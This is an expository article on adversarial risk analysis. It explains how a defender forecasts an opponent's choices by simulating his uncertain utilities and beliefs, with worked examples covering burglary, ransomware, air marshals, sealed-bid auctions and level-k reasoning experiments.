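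The two sets of beliefs can also differ when their averages agree. In the route example, both the user and the criminal expect an attack to take 60% of her assets if she has no key. She thinks there is a nearly 40% chance that she would lose more than nine tenths. Under his beliefs, with parameters at the middle of the range given in the paper's text, that chance is less than 1%. If she used his beliefs to value her own losses, her expected utility without the key would be about −34 instead of −107, well above the safe route's −89. She would still buy the key, but if it were out of stock she would wrongly go unprotected instead of taking the safe route.

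Rajala's second case, a nursing home that fears ransomware (criminals lock or steal its files and demand payment), shows how to decide how far apart the two sets of probabilities should be. Rajala gives both sides the same distribution for the effect of requiring a second proof of identity at login, with an average of 10% of intruders getting through, because it is common knowledge that this measure stops most of them. For software that detects intruders inside the network, Rajala gives both sides the same averages but makes the attacker less certain of them.

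An outsider cannot see whether the home has tamper-proof backups. The home puts its chance of recovering its files at 80% with them and 10% without them. The attacker's estimate of that chance is the same either way and averages about 54%, which Rajala bases on a survey of how often victims restore their files from backups. Buying the backups therefore does not deter him, but the plan with the highest expected utility still includes them because they reduce the home's losses if he attacks.

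When the decision-maker thinks her rival is about as well informed as she is, Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest using her own probability as the best guess at his, with some uncertainty around it. The shopkeeper could do this for a break-in if her alarm works, but not if only she knows that it is broken.

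## Forecasting the rival by solving his problem with uncertain inputs

The shopkeeper forecast the burglar's choice by asking what he stood to gain and lose, and how good he thought his chances were. ARA does this systematically. The decision-maker assumes that her rival maximises expected utility, as she does, and solves his decision tree for many possible combinations of his utilities and probabilities.

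The rival's real utility u_A and probabilities p_A are fixed but unknown to her. She replaces them with U_A and P_A, a random utility and a random probability, and F stands for her joint distribution over the two. His expected utility for each action then becomes uncertain as well:

Ψ_A(d,a) = ∫ U_A(a,s) P_A(s|d,a) ds

Her forecast is the probability, under F, that a is the best of all the actions x open to him:

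p_D(a|d) = P_F[a = arg max_x Ψ_A(d,x)]

Few real problems allow an exact answer, so analysts simulate. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, sets out the steps for a rival who sees her move. For each of her possible actions d, the analyst does the following:

1. Draw one utility function and one set of beliefs for the rival from F.
2. Using these, calculate the expected utility to him of each action he could take.
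3. Record the action with the highest expected utility.
4. Repeat many times, then divide the number of times each action came out best by the number of draws.

If he has to move without seeing her choice, each draw must also include his beliefs about it, which the next section covers.

Every version of the rival takes his best action with certainty. Her forecast is spread over several actions only because she is unsure which version she faces, so it narrows as she learns more about him.

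### To attack or to stay out

Ríos Insua and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. The rival either attacks or stays out, and an attack either succeeds or fails. His worst outcome is a failed attack, with utility 0, and his best is a successful one, with utility 1. Staying out has a utility u between 0 and 1.

With this scale, the expected utility of attacking is π, the chance of success as he sees it, and he attacks when π is greater than u. If he cares only about his average gain in money, u is the cost of an attack divided by the prize. For example, a rival who must spend €10,000 to win €30,000 has a u of one third.

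The defender is unsure of both numbers. She gives u a Beta(1,2) distribution, which has its highest density at 0, falls steadily to nothing at 1 and has a mean of one third. She thinks that he puts his chance of success somewhere between 0.5 and 1 if she is undefended, and between 0.1 and 0.4 if she is defended, with every value in each range equally likely. Five made-up draws show how the count works:

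| Draw | u | π, undefended | π, defended | If undefended | If defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.35 | attacks | attacks |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.22 | attacks | stays out |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.31 | stays out | stays out |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.18 | attacks | stays out |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.12 | attacks | attacks |

From these five draws she would estimate the probability of an attack at 4/5 without a defence and 2/5 with one. With a million draws, Ríos Insua and colleagues get 0.92 and 0.43.

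The exact answer takes only a few lines. For a Beta(1,2) variable, the probability that u is less than π is 2π − π². She averages this over the values π might take:

- Undefended, the mean of π is 0.75 and the mean of π² is 0.583, so P(attack) = 1.5 − 0.583 = 0.917.
- Defended, the mean of π is 0.25 and the mean of π² is 0.07, so P(attack) = 0.5 − 0.07 = 0.43.

Any rival bold enough to attack a defended target would also attack an undefended one, because the two ranges for π do not overlap. So she thinks there is a 43% chance that he will attack whether or not she defends, a 49% chance that a defence would deter him, and an 8% chance that he would not attack even an undefended target.

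### Why his average inputs are not enough

The simulation is needed because solving the rival's problem once, with the average value of each input, removes the uncertainty from the forecast. The average u is 0.33, and the average π is 0.75 without a defence and 0.25 with one. A rival with these values certainly attacks an undefended target and certainly leaves a defended one alone.

This shortcut can reverse her decision. In an illustrative example, not taken from Ríos Insua and colleagues, a successful attack costs her 100 and defending costs 65. She puts the true chance that an attack succeeds at 0.75 if she is undefended and 0.25 if she is defended, and she wants the lowest average cost.

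| How she forecasts | P(attack), undefended | P(attack), defended | Average cost, undefended | Average cost, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His average inputs | 1 | 0 | 75 | 65 |
| The full distributions | 0.917 | 0.43 | 68.75 | 75.75 |

The defender would buy the defence if she used only the averages, but not if she used the full distributions, because there is a large chance that she would pay 65 and still be attacked. The most she should pay is 58, whereas using the averages would lead her to pay up to 75.

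The shortcut can also make her spend too little. Suppose staying out is worth more to him, with u following a Beta(2,1) distribution whose mean is two thirds, and that he puts his chance of success against an undefended target anywhere from 0.2 to 1. A rival with the average values would stay out even if she did nothing, so the shortcut treats a defence as worthless. The full calculation gives a 41% chance of an attack on an undefended target, with an average cost of 31. A defence as effective as the earlier one would be worth about 29.

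The joint distribution of the attack's cost and prize also matters. Ríos Insua and colleagues assume for simplicity that the two are independent, but note that costlier attacks often bring larger gains. As an extreme case, suppose that she is unsure of both but knows that the prize is always three times the cost. For a rival who cares only about average money, u is then exactly one third. He certainly attacks an undefended target, and he attacks a defended one with probability 0.22. Her average cost is 75 if she does not defend and 70.6 if she does, so she should defend after all. An analyst who drew cost and prize independently would miss this, even with the right distribution for each.

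### Asking experts for the probability

She could instead judge the probability of an attack directly, without modelling him. Joshi and colleagues allow her to base this judgement on her own beliefs and experience. *Estimating Conditional Probabilities of Terrorist Attacks* (Levine, 2012) reports that because security analysts have little access to the adversary, they often get these probabilities from subject-matter experts. Levine's alternative is close to the simulation. The analyst expresses uncertainty about how the adversary trades one goal off against another, then solves for the probabilities of the different attacks.

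Direct judgement is quick and needs only one number for each action the rival might take against each of her defences. But an expert who gives a single number must weigh the rival's motives, means and view of her defences all at once. Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, ran into this difficulty when they interviewed experts. Specialists in biological weapons paid more attention to biological threats than nuclear specialists did, and some experts admitted that they had not really tried to account for the likelihood of less familiar scenarios.

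Direct judgements are also hard to reuse. If she thinks of a new defence, she has to question the experts again, whereas with a model of the rival she would only have to solve his problem for one more d. The tests described later address whether modelling the rival gives more accurate forecasts.

She can combine the two approaches. Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest splitting the forecast by some event b that would change the rival's behaviour, so that p_D(a|d) = Σ p_D(a|b,d) p_D(b). The shopkeeper might ask the police how likely it is that the burglar has an accomplice on her staff, then model his decision with and without one.

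### Probabilities proportional to his utility

Paté-Cornell and Guikema model the rival's problem, but they make the probability of each option proportional to its expected utility for him. In their example, with fictitious numbers, a terrorist group intends to attack the United States and chooses among four kinds of weapon. Each gets a score from 1 to 10 for symbolism, destruction and political disruption. The analyst adds the scores and adjusts the total for the group's own estimate of its chance of success. The expected utilities are 0.27 for a nuclear warhead, 5.6 for a smaller nuclear incident, 8.3 for smallpox and 12.2 for repeated conventional attacks. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 1%, 21%, 31% and 47%. (Multiplying the published scores by the published chances of success gives slightly different probabilities of 1%, 24%, 35% and 40%.) They then multiply each probability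 by the chance that the group intends an attack at all in the period, which they put at 40%.

Conventional attacks are the group's best option here, so by Rios and Rios Insua's objection it would always choose them. Paté-Cornell and Guikema had anticipated this objection, saying that analysts who knew the group's utilities for certain could give its best option probability 1, and that the proportional rule partly reflects the analysts' uncertainty about those utilities.

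The defence is weak because the rule ignores how uncertain the analysts are. An agency with an informant in the group's leadership and an agency that is guessing would get the same 47% if their best guesses agreed. In the simulation, the agency with the informant would use narrow distributions and get a forecast close to certainty.

The probabilities also depend on the zero point of the utility scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 points to every outcome, including failure, doesn't change the group's preferences, but it raises the probability of the nuclear warhead from 1% to 15%. It would not change the simulation's probabilities, since the best option in each draw would stay the same.

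Finally, the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the options. If she lists conventional attacks on the east coast and the west coast separately, each with an expected utility of 12.2, their combined probability rises to 63%. In the simulation, the combined probability would not change if the two entries had the same utility in every draw, because they would share the draws that the single entry won before.

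Still, the proportional rule needs only one guess per input and never rules out an option with positive expected utility. It was meant to rank threats roughly and does that reasonably well, but it is a poor way to estimate how much a defence would deter the rival.

### Counting what he did before

When she has met the rival often, she can forecast from his record. Banks and colleagues give a formula for this:

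π_D(a_i) = (α_i + x_i) / Σ(α_j + x_j)

Here x_i is the number of times he has taken action i, and α_i expresses her opinion before she saw any data, as if she had already seen him take that action α_i times. Suppose he has three possible actions and she starts with α = 1 for each. If he has taken the first action seven times, the second twice and the third never, her probabilities are 8/12, 3/12 and 1/12.

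Banks and colleagues offer this method for a rival she believes is non-strategic, meaning he does not reason about what she will do. For a rival who reacts to her defences, she would need a separate count for each defence, and she would have no count for a defence she has never used.

Serious attacks are also rare. In *Methods Development for Optimal Defense against Adaptive Adversaries*, Wang (2013) noted that several good databases of terrorist incidents exist, but knew of no study that had used them to infer what the attackers wanted. Past data can still help with parts of the model, such as how often attacks of a given kind succeed.

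### Building his beliefs

The analyst builds a distribution for each of the rival's probabilities by spreading some uncertainty around a best guess.

When there is only one event to consider, such as the success of a break-in, a beta distribution does this conveniently. The decision-maker gives a mean m and a variance v (the square of the standard deviation), and the analyst solves for the two parameters:

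α = m[m(1−m)/v − 1], β = (1−m)[m(1−m)/v − 1]

Suppose she thinks the burglar puts his chance at about 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then m is 0.3 and v is 0.01, which gives Beta(6,14). A uniform distribution with the same mean and variance would run from about 0.13 to 0.47.

If she learns that he has since watched ten break-ins at similar shops, two of them successful, she can add the successes to the first parameter and the failures to the second. This gives Beta(8,22), with a mean of 27%. It assumes that he revises his estimate sensibly after what he has seen.

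The variance needs as much thought as the mean. In the attack-or-not case, replacing Beta(1,2) for u with Beta(10,20) keeps the mean at one third but cuts the standard deviation from 0.24 to 0.08. The probability of an attack on a defended target falls from 0.43 to 0.26, and on an undefended one it rises to nearly 1. With the illustrative costs, the expected cost is now 71.5 if she defends and about 75 if she doesn't, so she should defend. Her best choice here depends on how unsure she is about u, which people often find harder to state than a best guess.

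For an event with several possible outcomes, the analyst can use a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta to a set of probabilities that must add up to 1. Suppose her best guess is that the burglar expects to escape with the goods half the time, to escape with nothing 30% of the time and to be caught 20% of the time. In the method of Ríos Insua and colleagues, she then makes only one more judgement, such as a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first probability. This fixes the sum of the parameters at 0.25/0.01 − 1 = 24, so the parameters are 12, 7.2 and 4.8. It also fixes her uncertainty about the other two probabilities. The chance of being caught, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.08, and if she is much less sure of it, she needs a more flexible distribution.

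For a continuous quantity, such as the fraction of her assets that he would seize, she can use a beta distribution with uncertain parameters, as in the route example. She can also use a Dirichlet process, which generates distributions that vary around her best guess.

### Building his utility

The rival will not compare lotteries for her analyst. Ríos Insua and colleagues cite a proposal by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney to ask experts the usual questions and have them answer on the rival's behalf. The experts' answers reflect their uncertainty about him, which the analyst must preserve.

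A rival usually has several goals. The analyst can score each option on each goal and add up the weighted scores, using a Dirichlet distribution to represent uncertainty about the weights. For example, suppose a thief wants money and notoriety. Robbing a warehouse scores 1 for money and 0.2 for notoriety, and robbing a museum scores 0.4 and 1. He prefers the warehouse if his weight on money is more than 4/7, or about 0.57. If the decision-maker's distribution for the two weights is Dirichlet with parameters 3 and 1, the mean weight on money is 0.75, and at that weight he would choose the warehouse. But there is a 19% chance that his weight is below 4/7, so she should give the museum a probability of 19%.

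The analyst must also model the rival's attitude to risk. Ríos Insua and colleagues turn the weighted score V into an exponential utility, exp(λV + c) for a rival who likes gambles and 1 − exp(−λV + c) for one who dislikes them. The analyst draws λ and c from uniform distributions, though she can set c to zero because it never changes which action is best for the rival. *Adversarial classification* (2018), which studies an opponent who alters data to mislead a classifier, also assumes he likes gambles. His utility is an exponential function of his gain minus his cost, with a coefficient drawn from a uniform distribution.

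In the route example, the criminal's taste for gambles affects the forecast for a user with a security key much more than the forecast for an unprotected user. If only his cost and gain are uncertain, and his beliefs are at the middle of the ranges given in the paper's text, a risk-neutral criminal would attack an unprotected user with probability 0.63 and a user with a key with probability 0.10. With his risk coefficient in the middle of its range, the probabilities are 0.66 and 0.23, the same as the published ones. Attacking a user with a key usually has a negative expected payoff, so whether he tries depends heavily on how much he likes risk.

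This method assumes that the opponent weighs consequences and picks the best option. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller examine this assumption for terrorists in *In the Opponent's Shoes*. They report, in its favour, that terrorists use riskier tactics only when these are more effective, and that they have quickly switched targets when security tightened. But they also argue that such models usually give the attacker fixed goals and an unbiased view of his chances, while many real attackers have neither.

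Some of these criticisms concern the inputs analysts choose for the model. The simulation doesn't require his beliefs to be accurate, since she draws P_A from what she thinks he believes, including his mistakes. He doesn't have to be selfish either. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller themselves suggest giving more weight to the cause than to the attacker's own life, and adding a benefit for acting out anger. A rival whose goals shift from week to week is harder to model, because a distribution that fitted him last month may not fit him now.

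### Finding his weights from rankings

Experts on terrorism are often not used to working with numbers, and Wang adds that many intelligence experts value consensus, which hides how much they disagree. Wang and her supervisor Vicki Bier therefore ask only for rankings. In their 2013 paper, *Expert Elicitation of Adversary Preferences Using Ordinal Judgments*, experts rank possible targets by their appeal to the attacker, and the analyst infers the weights that would explain the ranking.

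Suppose the attacker cares about damage and symbolic value. A fuel depot scores 1 on damage and 0 on symbolic value, a monument scores 0 and 1, and a railway station scores 0.7 on both. If w is his weight on damage, the depot is worth w to him, the monument 1 − w and the station 0.7. If an expert judges that he would rank them depot, station, monument, that implies w is above 0.7. The ranking station, depot, monument implies that w is between 0.5 and 0.7.

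One of Wang's two methods, Bayesian density estimation, gives each expert a distribution over only the weights that fit that expert's ranking, then averages these distributions. The defender can include her own starting opinion and decide how many experts it should count as. If it counts as one expert and gives every value of w equal probability, the combined forecast for three unprotected targets is 43% for the depot, 47% for the station and 10% for the monument.

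The other method, probabilistic inversion, starts from the same initial distribution and changes it as little as possible until it reproduces the share of experts who put each target in each place. It ignores which placings came from the same expert. In one of Wang's examples, two groups of three experts give different rankings, but in both groups each target comes first once, second once and third once. Probabilistic inversion gives the first goal an average weight of 0.29 for both groups, while Bayesian density estimation gives 0.25 for one and 0.32 for the other. Bayesian density estimation uses more of the information in the experts' rankings, but Wang warns that it may be too sensitive to small changes in them.

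No value of w would make an expert put the station last. If an expert does put it last, the attacker must have some goal that the analyst has left out. Wang allows for this by adding an unobserved attribute with its own weight and an unknown score for each target. In a made-up exercise with 20 American urban areas, the known attributes are expected property loss and population density. Two of the five experts in one group put Las Vegas in their top ten, although it scores near the bottom on both attributes. The same group also rates Los Angeles higher than the two attributes can explain, and Wang suggests adding the presence of a large entertainment industry as an attribute and rerunning the analysis.

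The unobserved attribute also protects the defender from overconfidence. Banks and colleagues point out that if the attacker's largest possible gain from one action is less than his smallest possible gain from another, whatever she does, the forecast gives the first action a probability of zero. That is right if she has listed all his goals. Wang proves that if the unobserved attribute can take any weight and any score, every target keeps some probability of attack, however much the defender spends on protecting it.

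Experts may also disagree about whether the attacker wants more or less of something. Some think a group seeks heavy casualties, while others think the same group avoids them for fear of losing support. Wang handles this by allowing negative weights.

In a trial of the ranking method, graduate students acted as proxies for attackers and ranked eight kinds of attack. The students knew about terrorism and came from countries where support for it is relatively common. For one proxy, Wang compares the resulting utilities with those obtained by asking him for weights directly. Both methods rated the same three attacks least attractive and three others fairly high, but they disagreed sharply about the remaining two. Using only his top three choices and his last gave nearly the same utilities as the full ranking. The comparison tests only how consistently one person answers two kinds of question,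 so it cannot show whether his answers resemble a real attacker's.

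## When the rival is forecasting too: simultaneous moves and the regress of beliefs

Hijackers deciding whether to seize a plane have to guess whether undercover marshals are on board, unlike a burglar who can check a shop wall for an alarm before he acts. The more likely they think marshals are, the less attractive an attempt becomes. To forecast what the hijackers will do, the defender therefore needs to know what they expect her to do. They may have worked that out by asking what she expects of them, and the problem does not determine where this regress should end.

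Game theorists end it by assuming common knowledge. Analysts who drop that assumption have to cut the chain somewhere themselves.

### The first two rounds

Suppose for a moment that the defender knows everything about her rival. He picks the action a that gives him the largest value of

Σ_d ψ_A(d,a) p_A(d)

where ψ_A(d,a) is his expected utility if she does d and he does a, and p_A(d) is his probability that she does d. He did not need the second term when he could see her move. Rios and Rios Insua replace each quantity with her uncertain picture of it, which gives the first round:

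p_D(a) = Pr[a = arg max_x Σ_d Ψ_A(d,x) P_A(d)]

She can build Ψ_A from her views of his utilities and his chances of success, as before. P_A(d) is harder because he is unsure what she will do, and she is unsure how likely he thinks each of her options is.

She may be able to judge P_A(d) directly. If she thinks he has worked through her problem, she can instead imitate him, and this is the second round. Her estimate of his probability that she does d is

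Pr[d = arg max_y Σ_a Ψ_D(y,a) P_D(a)]

Here Ψ_D is her estimate of his estimate of her expected utility, and P_D(a) is what she thinks he thinks she expects him to do. In a third round, she would find P_D(a) by solving his problem again, using beliefs one step further from anything she can observe.

Under Rios and Rios Insua's rule, the decision maker continues the regress only while she has some information about the utilities and probabilities at the next round. When that information runs out, she makes the last forecast by direct judgement. If she has no basis even for that, she uses an uninformative distribution, for example one that treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She then varies this distribution, and if her best action changes, she needs more intelligence before relying on the advice.

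Under this rule, the depth of the analysis depends on what the decision maker knows. If she has no basis for a judgement about the third step, she stops at two, even if her rival reasons five steps ahead.

### Air marshals

In Rios and Rios Insua's example, the defender gives utility 100 to a year with no marshals and no successful hijacking, and 80 to the same year with marshals, who cost money. A successful hijacking scores 10 without marshals and 0 with them. She thinks an attempt succeeds 80% of the time without marshals and 10% of the time with them. Averaging over success and failure gives:

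| Her choice | No attempt | Attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 80 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 80 = 72 |
| No marshals | 100 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 |

If q is the probability of an attempt, marshals are worth 80 − 8q and going without is worth 100 − 72q. The two are equal when 64q = 20, so she should use marshals if q is above 0.3125.

To find q, she considers two classes of attacker. With probability 0.8 she faces a Class I attacker, who can analyse her problem. For him she stops at the second round, where she puts a uniform distribution on the probability he thinks she gives to an attempt. He is also unsure of her utilities, which he places between 0 and 40 for a successful hijacking and between 60 and 100 for any other result. He knows only that marshals lower the chance of success. With these inputs, marshals are her best choice in about two thirds of the draws. She models his forecast as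 a beta distribution centred on that share, with a standard deviation of about 14 points.

She then works out his best choice. He puts his chance of success below one half if there are marshals and above one half if there are none, so on average he expects to succeed a little over 40% of the time. He values a success at 50 to 100, a failure at 0, and staying at home at 0 to 50, with low values the most likely. An attempt is worth about 35 to him on average, and staying at home about 17. The attempt is his best choice in 84% of the draws.

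Class II has the remaining probability of 0.2. The defender has no idea how a Class II attacker would analyse her problem, so she stops after one round and judges directly that he puts the probability of marshals at about 75%. He may also value staying at home more highly, at up to 100. He attempts a hijacking in 39% of the draws.

The forecast is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75. Rios and Rios Insua report expected utilities of 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without, so she should use them.

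The weights on the two classes do not affect this advice, because the forecast would exceed the threshold of 0.3125 even if all the weight were on Class II. The uniform distribution at the bottom of the regress does not affect it either. If a Class I opponent were certain that she expects no attempt, he would see at most an even chance of marshals, and his probability of trying would rise to about 0.9. If he were certain that she expects an attempt, it would fall to about 0.8. In both cases the overall forecast stays between about 0.7 and 0.8.

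She could have skipped the regress, because even a forecast of one half, made in complete ignorance, gives an expected utility of 76 with marshals and 64 without. The extra rounds would matter only if the threshold were higher. For example, if marshals were so expensive that a safe year with them scored 50 instead of 80, the threshold would be about 0.746, and a small change to the bottom distribution could reverse the advice.

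### An auction in which the stopping point matters

In *One-Sided Decision Support for Competitive Bidding*, Rios, Rios Insua and Banks use a rule of thumb to cut off the regress in a sealed-bid auction. Daphne values an item at 100 and thinks her only rival, Apollo, values it between 60 and 90, most likely at 80. She believes Apollo greatly overestimates her value, putting it about 100 above his own. She also believes he thinks she underestimates his value by about 50.

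As a rule of thumb, Apollo expects Daphne to bid about 70% of her value or about 70% of what she thinks his value is, whichever is smaller. If his value is 80, he expects a bid of about 21 (70% of 30) and bids slightly more. In 1,000 simulated cases, Daphne's best bid is 30.6, with an expected profit of 68.5.

Rios and colleagues then rerun the example for a Daphne who has no confidence in the rule. They raise the standard deviation around it from 1 to 100, so that Apollo considers almost any bid up to her value about equally likely. He then maximises (v − a) × a, where v is his value and a his bid, so he bids half of v. His bids now range from 30 to 45, with a peak at 40. Daphne's best reply is about 44.3, which earns her 55.3 on average.

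The recommendation is therefore not safe by the stopping rule's test. If Apollo bids half his value, a bid of 30.6 wins about one time in 400. If the rule of thumb is right, a bid of 44.3 is certain to win and earns 55.7, compared with 68.5 for the lower bid. Unless Daphne can learn more about Apollo, she would do well to give up those 13 units to guard against earning almost nothing.

### When he sees her move but not her reasons

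The regress can also arise when the attacker sees the defender's move, if she knows something he doesn't. In another example from Rios and Rios Insua, a defender has split her resources equally between two sites, and only she knows the split. An attack on a site fails with a probability equal to that site's share of the resources. She can move some resources from one site to the other, and the attacker will see how much she moves before he picks a site.

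At first the attacker wrongly believes that Site 1 has more than half of the defender's resources, perhaps 50% to 80%. When he sees her take resources away from Site 1, he may conclude that it had plenty to spare. How strongly he should conclude this depends on why she would make such a move, which depends in turn on what he thinks she expects him to do. Rios and Rios Insua end this regress by assuming he thinks she expects a simple attacker, one who picks the site he believes is weaker and learns nothing from her move.

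Her best choice is to move 15% of the resources from Site 1 to Site 2, leaving 35% at Site 1 and 65% at Site 2. She predicts that he will attack Site 2, the stronger one, with probability 0.94. Her chance of escaping unharmed is 0.06 × 0.35 + 0.94 × 0.65, or about 63%, compared with 50% if she keeps the even split. If she moved much more, he would begin to suspect that Site 1 was undefended.

The gain comes entirely from fooling him. If an informant has told him the real split, he attacks Site 1 and her chance falls to 35%. Moving the resources helps her only if he is more likely to attack Site 2 than Site 1, so she should judge how confident she is of that before she looks at the 63%.

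### Level-k reasoning

Economists can build the same chain from the bottom up. A level-0 player does not reason about others. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on.

Brenda, who valued an item at $150 and bid $75, was a level-1 bidder. She assumed that Charles would bid some unknown fraction of a value between zero and $200, without considering her. Suppose instead that Charles is a level-1 bidder who holds the same view of her. By the same calculation, he bids half his value. His bids are then spread evenly from zero to $100, and her best reply is the bid b that maximises (150 − b) × b, which is again $75. She would also bid $75 at level 3, level 4 and every level above.

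Usually the levels differ. Banks and colleagues take Daphne as a level-2 bidder for a rare book worth $175 to her. She thinks Apollo treats her as a level-0 bidder who offers a random fraction p of her value, with distribution p⁹, which means that she usually offers 90% or more. Suppose he takes her value to be $200. Then he thinks a bid of a beats hers with probability (a/200)⁹, and if the book is worth A to him, he maximises

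(A − a)(a/200)⁹

Setting the derivative to zero gives 9(A − a) = a, so he bids 90% of his value.

She does not know A. She gives it a triangular distribution from $140 to $200 with its peak at $170, so his bid has a triangular distribution from $126 to $180 with its peak at $153. For a bid b above the peak, her chance of winning is 1 − (180 − b)²/1458. She maximises

(175 − b)[1 − (180 − b)²/1458]

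and the best bid is about $156.2. She wins 61% of the time and makes about $11.50 on average.

The 2020 preprint by Banks and colleagues gives a bid of $161.67, which does not follow from these assumptions and would earn about $10.30. It also assumes a different belief for Apollo, that her value is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $200, and gives ((d − 100)/200)⁹ as the resulting distribution of her bid d. That expression reaches only 0.002 at her highest possible bid, where it should reach 1. The next line uses (a/200)⁹, which is correct if he takes her value to be exactly $200.

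If Apollo thought the book could be worth anywhere from $100 to $200 to her, he would bid about $129 instead of $153 when it was worth $170 to him, and her best bid would be about $138. Her belief about what he thinks the book is worth to her therefore changes her best bid by $18, and it is probably the input she knows least about.

For such inputs, *Auctions* (2015), a chapter of the book by Banks, Rios and Rios Insua, suggests that Daphne write down ten quite different versions of what Apollo might believe, weight them by how plausible she finds them, and average over them. It also advises reasoning exactly one level above the rival, since a player who goes further solves the wrong problem. If she is unsure of his level, she can weight the levels too, as the next section explains.

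### Mirroring

With level-k reasoning, she always assumes that the rival thinks less deeply than she does. With mirroring, she assumes that he analyses the contest as she does, and looks for a consistent pair of forecasts. Her forecast of his bids must match what he would bid given his forecast of hers, and vice versa. She starts from her distribution for his value and her opinion of his distribution for her value.

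*Auctions* has a case that can be solved exactly. In dollars, suppose that a bidder called Bonnie thinks the book is worth anything from zero to $200 to Clyde, and thinks he believes it is worth anything from zero to $100 to her. Writing x for a bid in hundreds of dollars, the two forecasts that fit together are

- 4x/(4 − 3x²), the probability that Clyde bids less than x;
- 8x/(4 + 3x²), his probability that Bonnie does.

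Both reach 1 at x = 2/3, so neither expects the other to bid more than $66.67. If the book is worth $80 to each of them, she should bid about $46 and he will bid about $36. She bids more because she thinks he probably wants the book more than she does.

A Bayes-Nash analysis with the same two distributions gives the same bids, but it requires the distributions to be common knowledge. With mirroring, Bonnie needs only her own opinions and can use her private knowledge. If the book is worth $150 to her, outside the range her rival imagines, she keeps the same forecast of his bids and bids $66.67 to maximise her profit against it. On her forecast this bid always wins, for a profit of $83.33.

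With more than two bidders the approaches differ more, because Bonnie may think that her rivals disagree about each other. If Alvin joins the auction, she needs opinions about both rivals' values, about what each rival thinks of the other bidders' values, and about what each rival thinks the other bidders think. The mirror calculation in *Auctions* then uses 14 distributions, compared with two when she faced Clyde alone.

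The chapter's level-2 calculation for three bidders takes a shortcut that is wrong in general. It finds Alvin's best bid against Bonnie alone and his best bid against Clyde alone, and assumes he makes the larger of the two, but he has to beat both at once. If the book is worth $80 to him and he thinks each rival is equally likely to bid anything from zero to $100, he would bid $40 against either one alone. Against both he should choose the bid a that maximises (80 − a) × a², which is about $53. If Bonnie used the shortcut, she would underestimate his bid and bid too low herself.

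In *Adversarial risk analysis for auctions using non-strategic play and level-k thinking*, Ejaz, Joshi and Joe (2021) assume that the wealthiest rival will bid the most, so Brenda has only one rival's bid to forecast. But she then ignores any poorer rival who wants the item more. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Auctions Using Mirror Equilibrium and Bayes Nash Equilibrium* extends mirroring to bidders with different wealth who dislike or enjoy risk.

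### What she has to judge

Banks and colleagues list the inputs that each approach requires, besides her own utilities and outcome probabilities. The list below arranges them by how the rival reasons:

| How he reasons | What she must supply |
|---|---|
| Does not consider her | Her probability for each of his actions, from records or experts |
| Level 1 | His utilities, his outcome probabilities and his forecast of her move |
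| Level 2 | His utilities and outcome probabilities, and hers as he sees them, with the forecast he thinks she has made of him |
| Seeks a Nash equilibrium | His utilities and outcome probabilities, and hers as he sees them |
| Mirrors her | The same as for a Nash equilibrium, with the condition that the two forecasts fit together |

Each further level replaces one forecast with three new inputs, so the number of inputs goes from three to five to seven. Mirroring needs only four, because it requires the forecasts to agree and so doesn't need a judgement about where the rival stops reasoning. It needs fewer judgements than a level-2 analysis but assumes more about his reasoning. A rival who stops after one step will not behave as the mirrored forecast predicts, however accurate the decision maker's picture of his values.

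### How many steps people take

Banks and colleagues say that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different choice.

In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receive that many. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra points. Someone who ignores the opponent asks for 20, a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and so on. *General Social Agents* (2025) notes that in equilibrium, players choose at random with fixed probabilities, mostly from 15 to 17, or levels 3 to 5. When Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein ran the game for a 2012 paper, 12% of players chose 19, 30% chose 18 and 32% chose 17.

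A player's choice does not show the reasoning behind it. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) therefore put 72 people into teams of two. Each player sent their teammate a suggested choice and a message defending it, before seeing what the teammate had written. Research assistants read the messages and recorded the lowest and highest level of reasoning that fitted each one.

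One of the games was a beauty contest, in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. On the cautious reading, 13 players were at level 0, 31 at level 1, 16 at level 2 and none higher, while 12 could not be classified. On the generous reading, 12 players were at level 3 or 4. The same people also played the 11–20 game, after two variants of it, and there 11 of the 59 classified players were at level 3 or 4 even on the cautious reading. That minority is too large for a defender to give such rivals no weight.

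A player in this game can also earn less by reasoning too many steps ahead. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Goeree, Louis and Zhang, in which 28% of players chose 19, 40% chose 18 and 11% chose 17 in the first round. Against that group, asking for 17 earns 17 + 0.4 × 20 = 25 points on average, more than any other number. A player who reasons one step further and asks for 16 earns only 18.2.

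The bottom level is more troublesome. In another version of the game, the numbers are in a row of boxes, descending from 19 at the far left, with 20 at the right-hand end. The bonus goes to a player who picks the box immediately to the left of the opponent's, so nine steps of reasoning separate 20 from 19. Yet players mostly chose 19 or 20, and 34 of the 47 who did gave the safety of the payment as a reason. An analyst who inferred levels from the choices alone would mistake many of them for very deep thinkers.

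Players also misjudged level 0, the players who do not reason about others. Those who did reason about others put 70% of their weight on a level-0 player choosing 20, but only 39% of level-0 players chose it. In an auction, Apollo might similarly be wrong about how an unthinking Daphne would bid. To forecast his bid, Daphne needs to know what he believes, and knowing how unthinking bidders actually behave does not help her.

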